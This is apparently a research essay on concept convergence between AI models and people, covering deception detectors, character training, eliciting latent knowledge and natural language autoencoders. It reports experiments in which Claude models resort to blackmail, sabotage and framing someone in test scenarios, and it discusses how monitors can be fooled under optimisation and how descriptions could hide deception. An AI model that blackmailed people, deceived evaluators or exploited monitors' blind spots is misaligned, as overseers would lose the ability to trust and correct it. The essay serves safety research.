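To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception. One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. Nyoma's trigger-trained GPT-2, for example, may have learned to give different answers when the trigger appears, without trying to make anyone believe them.

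Roleplay is another difficulty. One prompt in MASK, a widely used test of honesty, tells a model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security incident, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a lie for a character is not deceiving the reader, so it is unclear whether a good deception detector should flag this reply.

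A prompt can also change what a model believes, at least judging by its behaviour. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, asking it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be training a lie detector on a sincere mistake.

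Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around these problems:

- **Detecting known falsehoods instead of deception.** Examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- **Using the model's written reasoning.** A model that writes out a plan to mislead someone provides a clear example. But a detector trained on such cases may only detect words about deception, and miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.
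- **Fine-tuning a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it.** Researchers still have to check that the model acquired the belief, which is harder if it has also learned to hide it.
- **Studying agents at work.** An agent's actions can contradict what it says, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. But real cases have many possible explanations.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes detectors that read a model's representations more useful, but it also removes one of the best sources of examples for testing them.

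Deception may also have no single internal feature for a detector to find. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without having any feature for them, because each one can simply be the best move that its search finds. Smith and colleagues think that deception could arise in a similar way, as a pattern in a model's behaviour with no common internal cause. They claim that nobody can yet show that detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, not that these detectors will fail.

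### Are moral concepts more likely to be shared?

Today's language models probably share many moral concepts with people, because they pick up human judgements about lying and cruelty from the text they learn to predict, and because developers train them to avoid many of the same harms.

But both reasons depend on human data and deliberate training. A system that learned mainly by acting in the world would still have reason to represent weight and temperature, because they affect what happens next. It would have less reason to represent cruelty unless it had to predict people or its rewards depended on cruelty. Moral concepts are therefore probably common among current models but more sensitive than physical concepts to changes in training.

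Safety concepts are also harder to compare. People disagree about whether a white lie is wrong, for example, so there may be no single human concept for a model to match. Even extreme cases are hard to measure. When Li and colleagues had a language model rate how evil 200 answers were, its ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.60.

### How character training generalises

Character training is another test of whether moral concepts govern conduct. If a model has a general concept of acting well and the training connects its behaviour to that concept, a few examples should improve its conduct in situations very different from those examples. Otherwise, its conduct might improve only in similar situations.

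In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional scenarios where an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

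A much smaller dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked as well. Although the AI never faced a dilemma itself in this data, the training nearly eliminated its misconduct in the test scenarios. It also led to better results on a broader set of alignment tests than training on the scenarios had. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have).

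Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are hard to explain without some representation that connects advice, stories and actions. They don't show that this representation matches the human concept of good character, because Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour and did not identify the representation.

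Other evidence is less encouraging. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations very different from the training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

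Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that a model can learn about a character without fully adopting it. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model's answers about itself are weak evidence of how it behaves. Still, a model that can describe Claude's values and then report different ones as its own clearly has the concepts, but it is much less clear that they guide what it does.

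## How much convergence a safety claim needs

Models share many broad categories with people but fewer fine distinctions, and they sometimes apply a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way. Whether this partial match is enough depends on the safety claim. "This filter catches most insults" can be true despite many small mismatches, while a single mismatch could make "this model will never help anyone build a weapon" false.

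The table lists five requirements, from weakest to strongest.

| Requirement | Sample claim | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agreement:** the system sorts ordinary cases as people do | "The monitor flags threats in customer chats about as well as a trained moderator." | Agreement with human judges on a random sample of real chats |
| **Recoverability:** one can compute the human concept from the model's representations | "The model's representations show whether the user is probably a child." | A probe that works on new topics and new wording, and beats suitable controls |
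| **Unusual cases:** the match holds far from the training data | "The monitor recognises fraud in industries it has never seen." | Tests on unfamiliar cases, with labels from people who know more than the monitor does |
| **Resistance to search:** the match holds when something optimises against it | "The model cannot find a way to mislead its evaluators that the detector misses." | Failed attacks by people and AI systems that had access to the detector and a strong incentive to beat it |
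| **Full translation:** human terms can express the model's whole ontology | "The model has no dangerous goals of any kind." | A complete account of the model's concepts in human terms, which nobody has produced for a large model |

The order is only approximate. A keyword list can classify most threats correctly without representing what a threat is, so ordinary agreement doesn't guarantee recoverability. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents does guarantee recoverability when its conditions hold, but it bounds only the average error, so the match could still fail in rare cases.

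### Matching the requirement to the claim

Very few safety claims need a full translation of the AI's concepts into human ones. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow" questions about concrete things that people easily understand, such as whether a diamond is still in a room. They argue that honest answers to such questions may be enough to deploy AI safely. If an AI honestly answers that its plan will stop the room's camera from showing what is really happening, evaluators can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works.

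Claims that something is absent are the main exception, because "no dangerous goals of any kind" also covers goals that people have no word for. A developer could make a narrower claim, such as that the model took none of 50 listed actions in 10,000 trial tasks, but that would rule out much less.

Ordinary agreement is enough when nobody gains by fooling the system and mistakes are easy to correct, as with a tool that sorts customer complaints by topic. If the company starts selling a very different product, the tool also has to handle unusual cases. Resistance to search becomes necessary once somebody or something benefits from the system's mistakes, such as a user trying to get past a filter, a training process that rewards a model for passing a monitor, or a planner that keeps proposing plans until one gets through.

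A claim that a model doesn't deceive its evaluators nearly always needs resistance to search, because a model that is trying to deceive people will look for whatever they misjudge. A detector that works only on ordinary lies would probably fail in the cases the claim is about.

### What a search does to a 99% match

Suppose a detector approves or rejects plans, and agrees with human judges on 99% of them. An AI system considers 100 plans. If each plan has an independent 1% chance of being one on which the detector and the judges disagree, the chance of at least one disagreement is:

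1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A detector can pass thousands of tests and still be unreliable over a large search. Suppose a better detector makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests. If its true rate of disagreement were 0.1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tests therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one disagreement in a search over 1,000 plans is again 63%.

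| Rate of disagreement | Plans considered | Chance of at least one disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1% |

To keep the chance near 1%, a reviewer would need about 300 error-free tests for every plan the system might consider. That means 300,000 tests for a search over 1,000 plans and 300 million for a million plans.

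The system won't necessarily choose a misjudged plan when one exists. If it picked one of its 100 plans at random, the chance of picking a misjudged one would still be 1%. The chance of a bad outcome is 63% only if the system always prefers a misjudged plan when there is one, and if every disagreement is an approval of a bad plan. If half of the disagreements are harmless rejections of good plans, the figure falls to 39%. But a system that searches for whatever looks best is quite likely to prefer misjudged plans, because a plan that fakes a good result can look better than one that actually achieves a fairly good result.

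Assuming independence can make the detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose the 100 plans are ten groups of ten near-copies, and the detector judges all the plans in a group alike. Then there are only ten separate chances for a disagreement, and the probability of at least one falls from 63% to about 10%, so in this case assuming independence exaggerates the danger.

The same grouping in the tests has the opposite effect. If the 3,000 tests are 300 groups of ten near-copies, a perfect record counts as only 300 tests, and the upper limit on the rate of disagreement rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Evaluators often write tests by varying a template, so they could easily overestimate how much a perfect record shows.

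The calculation also assumes that the search draws plans from the same source as the tests, but a strong optimiser doesn't. It can use the detector's responses to move towards a mistake, as attacks that produce adversarial images do, and may find one far sooner than random sampling would. The 0.1% limit does not apply to plans unlike any the evaluators tested.

### Translating knowledge or predicting human answers

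All these figures depend on the assumption that the human judges are correct. If a plan fools both the judges and the detector, it counts as an agreement. Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge centers on this problem.

Their imaginary AI has a predictor, which takes a video of the vault and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Researchers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Ontology identification is the task of finding how the predictor's concepts correspond to human ones, so that the reporter can answer in human terms. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network in which arrows show which variables depend on which others.

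Training could produce either a direct translator, which reports where the diamond is according to the predictor's variables, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

| Situation | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is in the room | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
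| A thief takes it behind a faked picture | It is in the room | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can use only situations like the first two, where the reporters agree. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistakes.

Convergence makes the direct translator easier to find. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. If the predictor has something like the concept of a diamond, the translator can be very short, so the penalty favours it. If the predictor has only a huge number of variables for atoms, the translator could be longer than the simulator, and the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

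Convergence doesn't show which reporter the training produced, because the human simulator also uses human concepts in the same way people do. Finding human-like representations of diamonds, cameras and thieves would be consistent with either reporter. Convergence could even help the simulator. A predictor that has learned from a vast amount of human writing may already represent what people would believe, and the simulator could reuse this instead of building a model of human reasoning from scratch.

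Better training data only partly solves the problem. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This would expose a reporter that copies a naive viewer. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts could detect any trick a person had invented. It would fail only when the AI relied on something missing from those concepts, such as an obscure property of transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory.

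People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, and use it to label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues object that the best model might have no variable for "diamond". People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond. Convergence would help a great deal, because it would make the better model more likely to contain familiar concepts.

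Other proposals are based on how the reporter gets its answer. One could penalise a reporter for getting its answer only after the predictor has computed the video, since the diamond's location should be available earlier. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute what a viewer will believe before it computes whether the theft happens, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

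The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without translating anything in it.

It is unclear how much of the whole problem comes from humans and AI having different concepts. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes that the developers and the AI already agree on the variables in the environment, so the difficulties it describes would remain even if the AI shared every relevant concept. It leaves open what would count as an honest answer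 to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model of the world.

A reviewer can still learn from cases like the third row of the table if someone staged them and knows the truth. The reporter passes if it gives the true answer rather than the viewer's. Passing is evidence about unusual cases that involve tricks people can devise, but not about everything a more capable system might find.

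### Did words ever need shared concepts?

One could object that this discussion sets too high a standard for words, since people communicate successfully without checking that their concepts match. Two well-known philosophical arguments suggest why they can.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued against the idea that a speaker could have a set of concepts that nobody else could translate. To interpret someone's words, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true, because otherwise we could not connect the words to anything. If we could not translate any of a supposed language, we would have no reason to think it was a language.

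Davidson also thought that partial differences in concepts were hard to identify. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but their rear masts are in different places. If a friend sees a ketch and admires the "yawl", the friend may have misjudged the mast's position or may use the word differently. The more the friend gets right about other boats, the easier it is to treat this as a small disagreement within a shared language.

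Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt that a model that converses fluently has a completely alien ontology. But the agreement it requires is mostly about ordinary things and leaves room for exceptions, and one exception can make a safety claim fail. It also matters little to a reviewer whether a detector has an unusual concept of deception or the usual concept and some false beliefs, since it would miss the same lies either way.

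In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam argued that although he could not tell an elm from a beech, his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. If Putnam was right, a word doesn't need a matching concept in the speaker's head, and perhaps it doesn't need one in a model's representations either.

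Deferring to experts works well for some safety vocabulary. A reviewer who knows no chemistry can meaningfully claim that a model doesn't help people make nerve agents, because chemists can decide what counts as a nerve agent. It works less well for "deceive". In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths only about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Researchers also lack clear examples of strategic deception in models, so it is unclear whose judgement a reviewer should defer to.

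Putnam's argument also concerns what a word refers to, not how to recognise the thing. He could talk about elms even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. A monitor that checks thousands of conversations an hour has to recognise deception on its own. The claim that a model doesn't deceive people can therefore be meaningful without any convergence, but a detector can provide evidence for it only if the detector's concept of deception matches the human one closely enough.

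### Adding words for what does not match

If an existing word fits badly, people can invent another. In their 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for human concepts that machines need to learn and for machine concepts that people need to understand. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, as "doomscroll" is. It should also name something people can almost grasp already.

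They disagree that larger models will end up with human concepts anyway. They expect models to move away from human concepts once machines become better than people, since people do not yet know how to do what such machines can do. They also consider the objection that existing words can describe anything, and answer that a long description is hard to use. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats. On this view, full translation might be possible in principle but too unwieldy for a safety review.

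In one of their early experiments, they trained a new word for a model's own standard of quality. They had Google's Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma's average score was 3.8, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely "not good". Gemma responded sensibly to the word combined with "not", even though it had not seen that combination in training. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma tends to give almost everything a 4 out of 5.

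Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a small Gemma model. They added one new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the vector the model looks up when it reads the word. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word names, and a suitable answer.

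They trained words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers. To measure success, they compared the model's usual behaviour with the training examples and calculated how much of the gap the new word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

The average was 92%. The weakest result was 36%, for long answers, while most of the others were close to or slightly above 100%.

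The researchers then asked the model what each new word meant. It had never seen a definition, but it described the word for wrong answers as meaning a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The model could have made up such a description, so they used a plug-in test. They replaced the new word in the prompt with a description based on the model's answers and checked whether the model behaved the same way. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average.

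Single-word synonyms did much worse. The first synonym the model gave closed 25% of the gap on average, and some synonyms seem to reflect the embedding the word had when training began. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". A model's description of a word can therefore partly reflect where the word started instead of its effect.

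Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for a "lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the median answer from Gemini, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because the two models treat it as a request for brevity and people would not.

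This is a small but clear case where models match each other but not people. It also shows how to find such mismatches. The researchers did not have to guess that "lack" was special, because it came up in the model's output and the plug-in test confirmed it. But nearly all the concepts in the study were human ones chosen in advance, so the results are much better evidence that people can teach a model a word than that people can learn a concept only machines have.

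### Putting representations into words

Researchers can also train a model to describe representations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a representation h and writes a short description of it in English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the representations.

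The descriptions have already been useful in safety work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model represented its situation as a possible test, though it had not written this.

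The researchers also checked whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's representation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

However, the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading, and further training did not make these errors less common. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for general themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several points in the text.

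Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify a representation and still be wrong about what the representation does. For example, a description that mentions a safety test may correctly pick out a representation that responds to artificial-looking prompts, even if the model has no beliefs about being tested.

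*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction can't rule out misleading descriptions. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before producing its vector. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a person reading the descriptions would draw the wrong conclusion every time.

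In tests on two open models, Denamganaï did not find that private codes of this kind explained the main failures. Readers could usually tell which conversation a description came from, but they were poor at picking out a true account of the conversation from similar ones with one or two false details. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, a language model judge scored 12% with one model's descriptions and about 25% with the other's. It scored 92% to 100% with the conversation itself.

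Another test concerned whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which could not be determined from the conversation. A linear probe could detect this from the representations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The absence of a concept or motive from a description is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports more encouraging results on other tasks. In one, a small Qwen model had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With nearly every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own representations than when given the essays. The descriptions brought out information that the model represented but that was missing from its answers about the essays.

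They also found that training for longer could make the descriptions less useful. Scores for revealing the methods behind answers to mathematics problems rose at first, then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Penalising false claims made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague, so the researchers had to limit the penalty to a short final phase.

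Like the reporter in Christiano and colleagues' vault, the verbaliser might describe what a reader would take from the text instead of how the model interprets it. It first learns to imitate summaries of the text preceding each representation, and Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating this text could also satisfy the training objective. As with the diamond, the two interpretations are easiest to tell apart when they conflict and somebody knows the right answer.

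Describing individual features poses a similar difficulty. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe sparse autoencoder features from their directions alone. In one of the best setups, a judge found that 56% of the new descriptions agreed with existing ones on a broad set of features. The existing descriptions are guesses based on texts that activate each feature, so agreement does not show that either description is right.

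### What a reviewer could do with a new word

Suppose a detector for deception agrees with people on most lies, but misses misleading statements that are literally true and flags some fiction. A reviewer could call what it detects "deceive-M" (M for machine). The safety case would then include the claim that the model rarely produces deceive-M, and a separate description of how deceive-M differs from what people mean by "deceive". If the safety case used only the word "deceive", readers would not see this difference.

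A trained word would allow more than careful labelling. Hewitt and colleagues tested flattery and wrong answers but not strategic deception, so the following uses are still untested for it:

- **Finding out what the word covers.** The reviewer could train a word on examples of misleading answers, ask the model to describe it, and use the plug-in test to check the description. An odd synonym that passed the test would suggest that the model's concept includes something people had not considered.
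- **Producing harder test cases.** New words combine with ordinary language, so the reviewer could ask for an answer that is deceive-M but contains no false statement. People could then judge the answers and see whether the detector catches the misleading ones.
- **Checking a new version of the model.** The reviewer could train the word again after each major update and compare the descriptions and the test results with the old ones. A large change would be a reason to repeat the tests that relied on the word.

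Because the method changes nothing else in the model, the reviewer would be testing the same model that people use. But a word that makes the model mislead people on request doesn't show whether the model misleads them without being asked. To support a claim about that, the reviewer would still need a detector, cases in which someone knows the truth, and a serious search for cases where the detector fails.
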